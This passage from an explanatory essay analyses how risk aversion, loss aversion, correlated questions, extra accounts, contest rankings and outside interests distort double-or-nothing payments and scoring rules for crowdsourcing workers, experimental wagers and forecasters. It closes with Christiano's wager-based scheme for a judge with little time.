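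The formula applies only to someone who regards the 10 cents as already theirs. Someone who regards it as a prize still to be won sees a wrong answer as a missed gain, not a loss, and their cut-off stays at *T*. The wording of the offer can encourage either view. In one experiment, Shah and Zhou told workers "You start with 5.9 cents of bonus" and warned that a wrong answer would reduce it to zero, which sounds like a loss.

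### Stopping or playing on in a game show

The Dutch television show *Lingo* offered double or nothing for much larger sums. *Measuring Risk Attitudes in a Natural Experiment* (Beetsma and Schotman, 2001) used it to estimate how much contestants disliked risk. A pair of contestants reached the final with 50 guilders (about 25 US dollars) for each word they had guessed in the first part of the show. Before each of up to five rounds, they could stop and keep their money or play on. If they played on, they doubled their money if they survived the round and lost it all if they didn't.

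In each round the pair guessed a five-letter word, and the number of attempts they needed determined how many balls they drew from an urn, up to six. Numbered balls filled squares on a card, and completing a row, column or diagonal ended the game. The chance of surviving depended mostly on the card and the balls left in the urn, so an observer could work it out.

The two economists also summarised the study in *Risico-aversie in Lingo!*, published in the Dutch magazine ESB in 1999. The data covered 979 finals. Pairs started the final with 470 guilders on average and won just over 4,100. The summary describes a pair with 7,200 guilders before the last round and a survival chance of about 60%. Playing on has an expected payment of 8,640 guilders, but many people would stop.

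Pairs who lost could come back the next day, for up to three finals, so a loss mattered less in the first final than in the third. The share of pairs who stopped before the last round was 18% in first finals and 39% in third finals.

Beetsma and Schotman clearly rejected the assumption that contestants were risk-neutral. They expressed their estimates as the chance of winning that a typical contestant would need before risking a sum on double or nothing:

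| Wealth the contestant counts (guilders) | Sum at risk (guilders) | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 50,000 | 8,000 | 72% |

Fifty thousand guilders was roughly the median financial wealth of Dutch households. In the power formula, a cut-off of 67% corresponds to a γ of about 0.42. ESB explains that the true risk aversion may be higher, because contestants may have enjoyed playing and being on television. They may also have gambled more freely with money they had only just won. A crowdsourcing worker who receives a bonus at the start of a task also has newly acquired money, which could make the worker somewhat less cautious.

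These estimates assume that contestants knew their chances. Beetsma and Schotman also tried a version of the model in which contestants could misjudge them, and estimated that a contestant with a true chance of 60% acted as if it were more than 85%. Contestants that optimistic would have played on more often than they did unless they were also more averse to risk, so the estimate of risk aversion rose. The chance needed for a contestant with 50,000 guilders rose from 53% to 56% for a sum of 1,000, and from 72% to 88% for a sum of 8,000.

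Optimism and risk aversion can offset each other completely. Suppose a contestant plays on whenever the true chance of surviving is above 2/3. Any of the following would produce exactly that behaviour, using the power formula with no other wealth:

| What they think a true chance of 2/3 is | Risk aversion (γ) that makes them indifferent there |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.77 |

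The first contestant is a pessimist who doesn't mind risk, and the last is an optimist who strongly dislikes it. Beetsma and Schotman needed extra assumptions to estimate both traits. They gave utility a particular mathematical form and assumed that the believed chance depended on the true chance but not on the money at stake. If the believed chance doesn't change with the stake, a change in behaviour when the stake grows must come from risk aversion.

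The economists knew the odds of each gamble and wanted to learn about attitudes to risk. A payer who offers double or nothing on image labels wants to learn the odds as the worker sees them, but can't infer them from a single skip without already knowing the worker's attitude to risk.

### Wagers as a measure of awareness

Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity in a method called post-decision wagering. A person decides, for example, whether a pattern appeared on a screen, and then stakes a low or high amount on being right. They win the stake if they are right and lose it otherwise. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey proposed the method in 2007 as an objective measure of awareness. They reasoned that people who know they are right will bet high to earn more, so right answers with low wagers show knowledge the person is unaware of.

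Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for preferring wagers to questions. Wagers give people a financial reason to reveal what they know, and they don't require people to interpret words such as "confidence" or "awareness". The best-known participant, GY, had blindsight, meaning he could respond accurately to things in part of his visual field without reporting that he saw them. When he answered correctly about that part of the field, he bet high only 48% of the time.

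On a question with two possible answers, a low wager never has a higher expected payment than a high one, because the stakes are even-money and confidence in the likelier answer is at least 1/2. At a confidence of 0.6, a 50p wager gains 10p on average and a £10 wager gains £2. At exactly 1/2, both gain nothing on average. A risk-neutral person who cares about money should therefore bet high whenever their confidence is above 1/2, and could bet high every time without losing anything in expectation. If someone with confidence above 1/2 bets low, the reason must be something else, such as caution or a failure to work this out.

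People bet low even when they have some knowledge. Dienes and Seth describe an earlier experiment in which people could stake one, two or three tokens. Answers were more accurate when people staked two tokens than when they staked one, so the stake reflected confidence to some degree. But anyone confident enough to stake two tokens should have staked three.

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested whether the size of the wager matters when what people can see stays the same. They briefly showed 13 people a four-letter string, followed by a mask that made it hard to read, and asked whether it was a word. The string stayed on screen for 100%, 80% or 50% of the time the person needed to get 79% right. The person then made either a low wager, which was always 50p, or a high one, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block. Each person did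 2,880 trials over two days, and one randomly chosen trial from each block counted for money.

The size of the high wager didn't affect how well people recognised words, but as it grew, they bet high less often after right answers, even when the strings were easiest to see. The experimenter could therefore make people look more or less aware by changing only the size of the wager. Fleming and Dolan point out that GY's 48% might have been higher or lower with different stakes.

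They explain the result by loss aversion. In their model, losses weighed on average 2.74 times as much as gains, ranging from 1.94 to 4.53 across the 13 people. If λ is this ratio, the simple formula λ/(1 + λ) gives a confidence cut-off of 0.73 for the average and 0.66 to 0.82 across the range. Two people with a confidence of 0.75 could therefore make opposite choices.

A constant λ alone can't explain why the size of the wager mattered, because the stake cancels out of the formula. The value of gains must also grow more slowly than the pain of losses as the stake rises. Suppose winning £*V* is worth *V*^0.8 and losing it costs 2*V*^0.9. Someone choosing between bets of 50p and £1 then picks the larger bet when their confidence is above 0.69. If the choice is between 50p and £10, the threshold rises to 0.72. Fleming and Dolan considered only models with a difference of this kind between gains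 and losses. The experiment is strong evidence that wager size changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that loss aversion fully explains the change.

Large wagers also made the choices less informative. When the strings were hardest to see, a standard measure of how well people's wagers separated their right answers from their wrong ones fell from 0.91 with the £1 wager to 0.50 with the £10 wager. If people had only become more cautious, this measure would have stayed roughly constant. Across all the trials, people either bet high on a wrong answer or low on a right one 34% of the time with £1 at stake, and 45% of the time with £10. If high stakes add noise as well as caution, a payer can't correct for their effects just by moving the threshold.

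Persaud suggests control experiments within the same person to deal with differences in how people value money. This is a good partial defence, because if someone bets high on what they see in one part of the visual field and low on what they see in another, with the same stakes and accuracy, a fixed dislike of risk can't explain the difference. But these controls don't let a researcher compare two people or interpret a given share of high wagers on its own.

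Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, proved that the method works only if people are rational, are risk-neutral and have no prior expectation about which signal is coming. They found that a loss-averse person does better to bet low when their confidence is within some range around 1/2. If losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2), a person who thinks the chance that a pattern appeared is anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3 bets low, so the wager can't distinguish someone who has no idea from someone who thinks the pattern fairly likely.

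Some experimenters use instructions to discourage cautious betting. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, the experimenters told people that they could bet high every time but should avoid betting low every time. This advice is sound given the expected payments, but the wagers then depend partly on how closely people follow it.

Wagers have not done better than plain questions, either. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, review an experiment that used the same four-point format for wagers, confidence ratings and descriptions of how clearly people saw something. Descriptions of clarity tracked accuracy best, followed by confidence ratings and then wagers.

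### Who holds back

Dienes and Seth compared wagers with plain confidence reports, using the same letter-string task as in their no-loss gambling study. After each judgement, 40 students staked one or two sweets, and another 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The first group staked one sweet on 63% of judgements, while the second reported guessing on 46%, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

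The students also said what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning £10, and for the same chance of winning £100. A risk-neutral person would pay £11 for the two together. Among the 30 students in the wagering group who answered, those who would pay less tended to make wagers that separated their right and wrong judgements less well. The correlation was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.74 by the standard formula. Among the 20 who answered in the other group, the correlation was −0.28, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

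*The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* used each person's measured risk aversion to predict their wagers in a card game, and found that it explained some but not all of the low wagers.

Exams that penalize wrong answers show the same pattern. Fleming and Dolan cite a study by Philip Higham in which students could omit questions on a scholastic aptitude test. A larger penalty made them more reluctant to answer, which lowered their scores. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Katherine Baldiga (2014) gave people practice questions from an American history test. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty, and when she presented the questions as a real admissions test, women skipped more than men did. The women knew as much as the men and were as confident, and differences in attitudes to risk explained only part of the gap. People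 who skipped questions also scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

*The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) found that the gender gap in the number of questions skipped on Chile's high-stakes national university entrance exam shrank by 70% after the exam stopped penalizing wrong answers.

Skipping almost never raises the expected score under such small penalties, or under the correction for guessing, so most skips on such a test reflect temperament or misunderstanding. If the penalty were larger, some skips would be the right choice, and the examiner could not distinguish them from overcautious ones.

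### What caution does to a stated number

Asking for a probability and scoring it doesn't remove the problem, but the distortion is more gradual. Under the quadratic rule that pays a dollar minus the squared error, a person with a confidence above 1/2 earns more if they are right. If they are also risk-averse, they will give up some of that larger payment to increase the smaller one, by stating a number closer to 1/2. With utility *u*, whose slope is *u*′, the best report *q* at a confidence of *p* satisfies

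*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(payment if right)/*u*′(payment if wrong)

For a risk-neutral person, the slope of utility is the same everywhere, so *q* = *p*. The table shows the best reports for someone who has square-root utility and ignores their other money, alongside their choice when offered double or nothing.

| Confidence | Number they state | Double or nothing at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
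| 0.6 | 0.58 | Skip |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | Skip |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | Answer |

The stated numbers are too low but still rise with confidence, so a payer who knew the person's utility function could recover the true values. Under double or nothing, the payer can't distinguish this person's confidence of 0.7 from a complete guess. Asking for a number also reduces the distortion, because the payer pays something even after a wrong answer, unless the person stated 1.

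Other money that depends on the event also distorts reports. Suppose the same person thinks an event has an even chance of happening and will receive a separate dollar if it does. They will be poorer if it doesn't, so they want the score to pay more in that case, and their best report is about 0.41 instead of 0.5. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied these distortions for all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse people, using theory and an experiment. They found that the distortions depend on the size of the payments, on whether the person has a financial stake in the event and on whether they can hedge with another decision.

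### Whether the stakes are too small to matter

The arithmetic supports Shah and Zhou's reply that a crowdsourcing worker's many small payments soon average out. Suppose a worker does 100 tasks like the one with three dogs. Answering A and B each time earns $21.60 on average, with a standard deviation of about $2. Answering only A earns $18.00, with a standard deviation of 60 cents. Almost anyone who cares about the day's total should prefer the first strategy, even though it pays no bonus on nearly half the tasks.

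A worker's cut-off can depend on whether they consider a task's pay alone or together with other earnings. In one of Shah and Zhou's tasks, workers identified photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge for a fixed 3 cents plus a bonus that started at 5.9 cents and grew by half with each right answer on a gold-standard question. The payment was meant to make workers answer only when their confidence was above 2/3. A worker with square-root utility, deciding whether to answer one such question and skip the others, would have a cut-off of 0.73 if they counted only the pay for this task. If they also counted $5 earned earlier in the day, their cut-off would be 0.668, almost exactly the intended threshold.

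The experiment with sweets suggests that people don't always add up their gains and losses. The wagering group judged 65% of the 60 strings correctly on average. A student with that accuracy who staked two sweets every time would expect to gain 36 sweets, twice as many as by always staking one, and would end in debt about once in a thousand times. Dienes and Seth didn't collect debts anyway. Yet the students staked only one sweet on most judgements. They learned the results only at the end, so they didn't know how accurate they were, and some of the low wagers probably came from real doubt. But crowdsourcing workers often don't find out which answers were wrong either.

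Small stakes may also reduce ordinary risk aversion without removing loss aversion. In *Computationally-defined markers of uncertainty aversion predict emotional responses during a global pandemic*, 479 people chose between gambles and sure sums for low stakes. Overall they slightly preferred to gamble, which the researchers attribute to the low stakes. But they were still loss averse, gambling less readily when they could lose money than when they could only fail to win it. This fits the two formulas, since counting a person's other money makes ordinary risk aversion vanish for small sums, while λ/(1 + λ) is the same for a cent as for a hundred dollars.

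Shah and Zhou's reply is therefore sound for workers who judge their pay by the day, and Fleming and Dolan's results support it to the extent that people were less cautious with smaller wagers. It is weaker for workers who react to each bonus separately. Shah and Zhou say they don't expect someone who meets their rule in only a handful of tasks to act exactly as the theory requires. A payer could help by describing the bonus as something to win instead of something to lose, and by showing workers their total for the day. Both changes are cheap and leave the expected payments the same.

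### Adjusting the payment to the person

For cases where caution does matter, Shah and Zhou show how to adapt their rule to any increasing utility function *U* that the payer knows. The payer calculates the multiplicative payment in units of utility and then converts it back to money:

payment = *U*⁻¹(*U*(minimum) + (*U*(maximum) − *U*(minimum)) × *T^G* × (product of the *G* factors))

The worker's expected utility then behaves as expected payment does for a risk-neutral worker, so honesty is again the best choice. Shah and Zhou also prove that no other rule makes honesty the best choice for a worker with this utility function while satisfying the no-free-lunch condition.

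With square-root utility, three gold-standard questions, a threshold of 1/2 and a maximum of 80 cents, a worker who makes no mistakes now gets 1.25, 5, 20 or 80 cents for zero, one, two or three right answers, so each right answer quadruples the bonus. The cautious worker with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 answers A and B again, as the payer wants. But their expected payment is 10.8 cents, half of what an honest worker could expect under the original rule, so the payer may have to raise the maximum to keep them.

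The larger problem is that the adjustment is right only for workers with the risk aversion it assumes. A risk-neutral worker who faces the quadrupling rule would answer C as well, because their cut-off falls to 1/4. In general, if the payer designs the rule for a risk aversion of γ₀ and the worker's is γ, the cut-off is *T*^((1−γ)/(1−γ₀)).

| Worker's risk aversion (γ) | Rule for γ₀ = 0 | Rule for γ₀ = 0.25 | Rule for γ₀ = 0.5 |
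|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

No fixed sums of money can suit everyone. Suppose a right answer gains *g* and a wrong one loses *l*, compared with skipping. A person who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains answers when *p*/(1 − *p*) is above λ*l*/*g*. Whatever *g* and *l* the payer chooses, this cut-off is different for people with different values of λ. Ferraioli and colleagues prove a related result for measures of awareness: if only the report and the signal determine the payment, no rule can give people of every risk attitude a strict reason to reveal whether they were aware. (Paying in chances of a prize escapes the proof by adding a random draw.)

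The payer could measure each worker's attitude to risk and adjust the payment to match, but the measurement may not carry over to the task. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* found no correlation between people's risk aversion in a separate test and in the card game. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, found in four experiments that people's loss aversion depended on the range of gains and losses they had seen. Varying those ranges could make people weight losses more than gains, the same as gains, or less than gains. A payer who changes the sums to match a worker's attitude may therefore also change the attitude.

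If the payer only wants fewer wrong labels, a cautious worker does little harm. The worker answers only when at least 0.71 confident, rather than 0.5, so the payer gets fewer but more accurate labels. But if the payer wants to compare people, as an examiner does, or to treat each skip as a confidence below *T*, the same caution leads to wrong conclusions, and asking more questions of the same kind will not correct them.

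## How the payment can be gamed

Shah and Zhou thought that workers and bloggers would look for ways to beat their payment only once it had been used for a long time or offered larger sums, and that incentive compatibility would then protect the payer. They concluded that the system "cannot be gamed in the long run". Their proof assumes a single worker who can't tell which questions are gold-standard, whose chances of being right on different questions are independent, and who cares only about the expected payment from this task. Each of these assumptions can fail, and some failures are easy to exploit.

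### Answers that stand or fall together

Suppose the threshold *T* is 0.7 and two gold-standard photographs plainly show the same dog. A worker is 60% sure that it is a husky, so the payer wants the worker to skip both. Answering only one multiplies the expected bonus by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. But if the worker gives the same answer to both, the answers are right or wrong together. The chance that both are right is still 0.6, so the expected bonus is multiplied by 0.6/0.7², or 1.22. An honest worker who skips both earns less on average than one who answers both. With *k* photographs of the same dog, the confidence needed to gain from answering them all falls from *T* to *T^k*, which is 0.34 for three.

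Partial dependence between answers is enough to game the payment. Answering two questions at a confidence of 0.6 each pays more on average than skipping them if the chance of getting both right is above 0.49. That requires a correlation of about 0.54 between getting one right and getting the other right.

Dependence can also make people skip questions they should answer. Suppose the two photographs show different dogs, the worker knows that at least one is a husky, and they are 75% sure of each. The chance that both are huskies is then 0.5. Answering "husky" to one question and skipping the other multiplies the expected bonus by 1.07, while answering "husky" to both multiplies it by 1.02. The worker therefore earns more on average by skipping one question, even though their confidence in each answer is above the threshold.

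With plain doubling and yes-or-no questions, a worker may gain by giving an answer they think is wrong. Suppose they are 60% sure that each of two dogs is a husky, and they know that at least one is. Two correct answers would quadruple the bonus. Answering yes for both dogs has a 0.2 chance of being right, so it multiplies the expected bonus by 0.8. Answering yes for one and no for the other has a 0.4 chance of being right, so it multiplies the expected bonus by 1.6.

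Forecasts are especially vulnerable because one event can settle many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in September 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on the coming presidential election. If ten questions depended entirely on the winner, and a forecaster was 60% sure who that would be, the payer would want them to skip all ten at a threshold of 0.7. But answering all ten would multiply the forecaster's expected bonus by 21.

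Additive payment avoids the problem, but it pays more to people who guess or skip everything. To keep multiplicative payment, a payer can use at most one gold-standard question from each group of related questions, if the groups are easy to identify. But if workers may have misread the instructions, all the questions are related, and the payer could use only one gold-standard question for the whole task. Skipping everything would then earn 70% of the largest bonus.

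### Empty work and extra accounts

Every incentive-compatible rule must pay something to a worker who skips every question, so someone with many accounts can collect the starting sum many times. In the example with three gold-standard questions and a maximum of 80 cents, each skipped task earns 10 cents, so a hundred accounts would earn $10 without providing any labels. The total would be $40 under additive payment, and 31 cents under multiplicative payment with eight gold-standard questions.

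Adding more gold-standard questions makes the bonus for an account that answers no questions nearly worthless, but each such account would still collect any fixed payment, such as the 3 cents in the Golden Gate Bridge task.

Extra accounts can also find the gold-standard questions. Suppose every account gets the same ones, and an account answers a single question and skips the rest. The bonus reveals whether that question is gold-standard: it is 10 cents if the question isn't, 20 cents if it is and the answer was right, and zero if it is and the answer was wrong. Thirty accounts can test thirty questions this way, mostly earning 10 cents each, and the next account can collect the full 80 cents. The payer can prevent this by drawing different gold-standard questions for each worker, which requires a larger stock of known answers.

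The usual defence is to make accounts hard to obtain. Shah and Zhou admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks and had at least 95% of their work approved. This makes each false account more work to build, but it also shuts out honest newcomers, and a dishonest worker can reuse an established account for many tasks.

Forecasting sites have a different problem with extra accounts, because many of them score people against each other. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that a forecaster could create puppet accounts that make bad forecasts on the same questions. Suppose you and four others each have an average squared error of 0.20. If you add five puppets, each with an error of 1, the average error of everyone else rises to 0.64, and your 0.20 looks excellent by comparison. The four others benefit as much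 as you do, so the trick works best on questions that few people answer.

Puppets lose money if every account has to pay for its bad forecasts. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's, so some people receive money and others pay it. At a dollar per unit of error, your main account would gain 44 cents, but your five puppets would lose $2.22 in total. This defence needs participants who can be made to pay, which rules out crowdsourcing platforms. If the organiser covers the losses with a subsidy for each account, puppets may become profitable again.

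### Recognising the gold-standard questions

Workers can exploit gold-standard questions without knowing the answers, as long as they know which questions they are. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) designed a way for workers to identify these questions together. Known answers are expensive, so payers reuse a small set of gold-standard questions, which workers therefore see more often than the others. In a typical job, a payer might mix 100 gold-standard questions with 2,000 ordinary ones. Each worker starts with a quiz of ten gold-standard questions and then sees one more on every page of ten questions. After 50 workers have done the quiz and one page, each gold-standard question has appeared 5.5 times on average, while the payer shows each ordinary question to only three people.

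The attack uses a browser plug-in that turns each question into a short code and sends it to a shared server. Similar questions get similar codes, so small changes in wording don't hide a repeat. The server counts how often each question has appeared, splits the counts into a frequent group and a rare group, and sends each worker an estimate of how likely a question is to be gold-standard.

Checco and colleagues simulated the attack on the records of a real job in which 336 people classified political texts. They assumed all workers joined in, answered flagged questions as they originally had, and answered the rest at random. The simulated workers' accuracy on the gold-standard questions stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working. When the payer used relatively few gold-standard questions or few workers per question, workers eventually finished in a fifth of the original time. In a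 larger job, they saved about half the time. But if only a tenth of the workers had joined in, the time saved would have been negligible.

Unlike that job, multiplicative payment allows no mistakes. A worker who guessed on every unflagged question would lose the whole bonus if the plug-in missed a gold-standard question and the guess was wrong. Under Shah and Zhou's rule, a safer way to cheat is to answer only the flagged questions and skip the rest. If the worker answers the flagged questions correctly, they earn 80 cents when the plug-in finds all three gold-standard questions and 40 cents when it misses one. The payer gets no new labels, but no false ones either, and can spot the cheating by comparing how often a worker skips gold-standard and ordinary questions.

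Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues studied 244 workers across three versions of a task classifying customer reviews of shoes and clothes, and gave some of them a working plug-in. People with the plug-in spent more time on flagged questions but didn't neglect the others. After the first three pages, their accuracy on unflagged questions was 92%, compared with 64% for people without it. Checco and colleagues suggest that the plug-in may have reduced stress. This is weak evidence of how determined cheats would behave, because the payer had supplied the plug-in and told workers about it, and nobody did more than a few pages. When the plug-in missed a third of the gold-standard questions, people worked much as they did without it.

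The defences are expensive, laborious or weak. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold-standard questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-used gold-standard question next made almost no difference in their simulation. Payers could generate new gold-standard questions for each worker, which takes careful design, or disguise the page's code, which may require rebuilding the platform. They could also look for people who answer ordinary questions suspiciously fast, but this would flag some honest fast workers, and cheats could avoid it by working on several tasks at once.

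Another option is to mark the gold-standard questions openly. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested this in tasks such as outlining objects in images. Testing people both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible questions can teach people and remind them to take care, but a double-or-nothing payment based on them would give people no reason to be honest on the other questions.

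### Contests with one prize

A rule that makes honesty the best way to earn a high score may not make it the best way to finish first. Suppose 1,024 people each start with a dollar and stake everything they have on each of ten tosses of their own coin. On average, one of them finishes with $1,024. A skilled gambler who also starts with a dollar, is right 60% of the time and stakes 20% of their money each round, as Kelly's rule recommends, has at most $6.19 after ten rounds.

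The skilled gambler can still win by holding back if every coin-tosser goes broke, which happens 37% of the time. But with 10,000 coin-tossers the chance is less than 0.01%, and it approaches zero as more join. With 10,000, the skilled gambler can expect about ten times as large a share of the prize by staking everything every round as by holding back, although they would go broke more than 99% of the time.

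Strictly proper scores have the same weakness in contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two people who believe an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first person gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks her chance of winning is 0.2. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 0.8. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that people who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Well-calibrated people then look overconfident, which misleads readers who take the numbers at face value, though readers who know the size of the exaggeration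 can correct for it.

Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf, quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, also chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning".

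Sempere and Lawsen estimated how much a perfect forecaster could gain by distorting its answers. In their simulation of a contest with five questions and 30 other players, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it answered honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two answers. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single answer helped much less.

Asking enough questions doesn't always make honesty the best strategy, though many organisers assume it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by sounding less sure. In their example, one person knows which side of each event has a 90% chance, while everyone else knows nothing and states 50%. Under squared penalties, stating 90% beats the others only if more than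 70% of the likely sides come up, while stating 70% beats them if more than 60% do. The gain is small, since with 32 events the forecaster loses about one contest in 1,200 by being honest and about one in 180,000 by hedging. But a contestant who cares only about winning will still hedge, and the organiser will receive 70% instead of 90%.

Adding questions also helps less when the questions are related. A forecaster who treats an uncertain election as settled may get dozens of later questions all right or all wrong, and someone who guessed the election correctly will probably top the ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several periods with different starting dates, so that the same election affects only one period. That takes longer or requires reliable questions about the past. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models make such bets consistently,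 but an overconfident model can rank highly even if nobody intended it to be overconfident.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore use a lottery. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each person's chance of the prize is

(1 + own score − average of the others' scores)/*n*

You can't change the others' scores, so you do best by maximising your own expected score. The lottery also removes the problem of attitudes to risk. However, in a contest with *n* people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so with 100 people even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

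Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This picks the best forecaster more reliably, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of events grows. But honest reporting is guaranteed to be a forecaster's best strategy only if learning about one event wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about another, which rules out questions that all depend on the same election.

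Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but warn that if skill earns few extra tickets, people have little reason to work hard, and if it earns many, they again have a reason to exaggerate. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, find that in crowdsourcing, paying by rank can motivate effort more cheaply than paying in proportion to scores. A winner-take-all prize also gives people a reason to make their scores more variable, but under the paper's statistical assumptions, the payer can remove that incentive by adding random noise to everyone's score. The noise weakens the reward for effort, though ranking still did better than proportional payment in the paper's simulations.

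Some distortions come from the scoring rule itself. Sempere and Lawsen found one on Good Judgment Open, which weighted scores by how long a forecaster had been active on a question. If a question ended early, the site treated the shortened period as the question's full length. Suppose a year-long question asks about an event that has a 10% chance of happening within the first two weeks and otherwise won't happen. A mistake in those two weeks counts fully if the event happens, but has a weight of only 2/52 if it doesn't, so the best first forecast is 74% rather than 10%. Weighting by the question's planned length fixes this, but makes questions that end early count for less.

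### Interests outside the payment

Someone whose other income depends on the same event may use the offer as insurance. Suppose a person with square-root utility can keep $10 or risk it for $20 if it rains on Saturday. With no other money, their cut-off is 0.71, as before. If they will also earn $30 from a market stall, but only if it stays dry, the bet pays when they most need money, and their cut-off falls to 0.39. If they will instead earn the $30 by selling umbrellas, but only if it rains, their cut-off rises to 0.81.

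Paying in chances of a prize reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, because the prize is worth more to the person on a day when they earn nothing else. With a $20 prize and an even-chance ticket as the alternative, the stallholder bets on rain above a confidence of 0.26 and the umbrella seller above 0.74, though the payer wanted both to use a threshold of 0.5. A smaller prize doesn't solve the problem, since even a few cents are worth more to someone with no other income that day. The distortion is small only for people whose other gains or losses from the event are small compared with their total wealth. A payer can choose such people, but may then exclude those who know most about the event.

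Some people can also change the outcome they are forecasting. Suppose an engineer thinks a project has a 60% chance of finishing on time and will receive a dollar minus the squared error of their forecast. The engineer earns 76 cents on average by honestly stating 60%, but can earn the full dollar by quietly making sure the project is late and stating 0%. Any rule that pays more for greater certainty gives people a reason to make events more predictable, and making something fail is often easier than making it succeed.

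In a market, it can be enough to change what other people believe. Sempere and Lawsen cite a 2017 poll from an outfit called Delphi Analytica, which put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and ended the day at 70. Someone who knew that the poll was fake could have bought at 63 and sold at 70 well before the election. (The pollster denied trying to move the market.)

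Gold-standard questions are safe from this kind of interference because their answers are already fixed. With forecasts, the payer can exclude people who control the outcome or keep the payment too small to justify interfering. Excluding these people loses information, since the engineer probably knows more than anyone else about whether the project will be late.

### Disputes that are costly to judge

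Sometimes a question can be settled only by the verdict of a judge who has little time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested using wagers to decide when the judge needs to listen. In *Of arguments and wagers* (2020), first published in 2014, Alice and Bob disagree and both want to convince Judy. Judy asks each of them to accept a bet in which the person she eventually agrees with wins $100 and the other loses $100. If one refuses, she can settle the matter without hearing the arguments. If both accept, she listens and decides. Each bet is a double-or-nothing offer on Judy's opinion, so it measures confidence in persuading her, which may differ from confidence in being right.

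Judy can also vary the odds. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have more than a 2/3 chance of winning, so both will risk $20 to gain $10. Judy makes this bet with each of them. She collects $20 from the loser and pays the winner $10, so she earns $10 whatever she decides.

At very small stakes this will nearly always happen, because each of them will pay a little for a chance to convince her. Judy therefore raises the stakes until either Alice and Bob accept nearly the same odds or the gap between their odds is large enough to pay for her time. If they accept nearly the same odds, she takes those odds as her probability and doesn't hear the case. Otherwise she hears the arguments, and her pay doesn't depend on the verdict. Bets of $100 to gain $50 from each of them would cover a $50 cost, for example.

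The same method can settle the smaller claims inside an argument. If Alice summarises a study and Bob thinks her summary is misleading, he can offer another, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful. In Christiano's example, they disagree about the number of trees in North America. They can divide the question by country, then by region, and so on until they disagree about a single hill, where the truth is easy to check. A liar should lose money at some step, so Judy may rarely need to check anything.

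For long arguments, Christiano replaces dollars with points that stand for minutes of Judy's attention. Each side starts with a budget and can make no more claims once the budget runs out. To keep luck from deciding the result, the stake on each of *N* similar claims should be no more than 1/√*N* of the total, or a tenth for a hundred claims.

A reader, cousin_it, objected that the odds would depend on who was richer and so more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one side can risk a sum equal to the value of Judy's time, and that if nobody can, Judy has to risk her own attention by giving out a budget of minutes. This answers the objection when hearing a case costs little compared with what people can afford to risk. But suppose hearing a case costs $50 of Judy's time, and Alice is right but can risk only $20. Bob can then outbid her, and Judy may accept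 his view without listening. A budget of minutes protects Alice but uses up time that Judy wanted to save.

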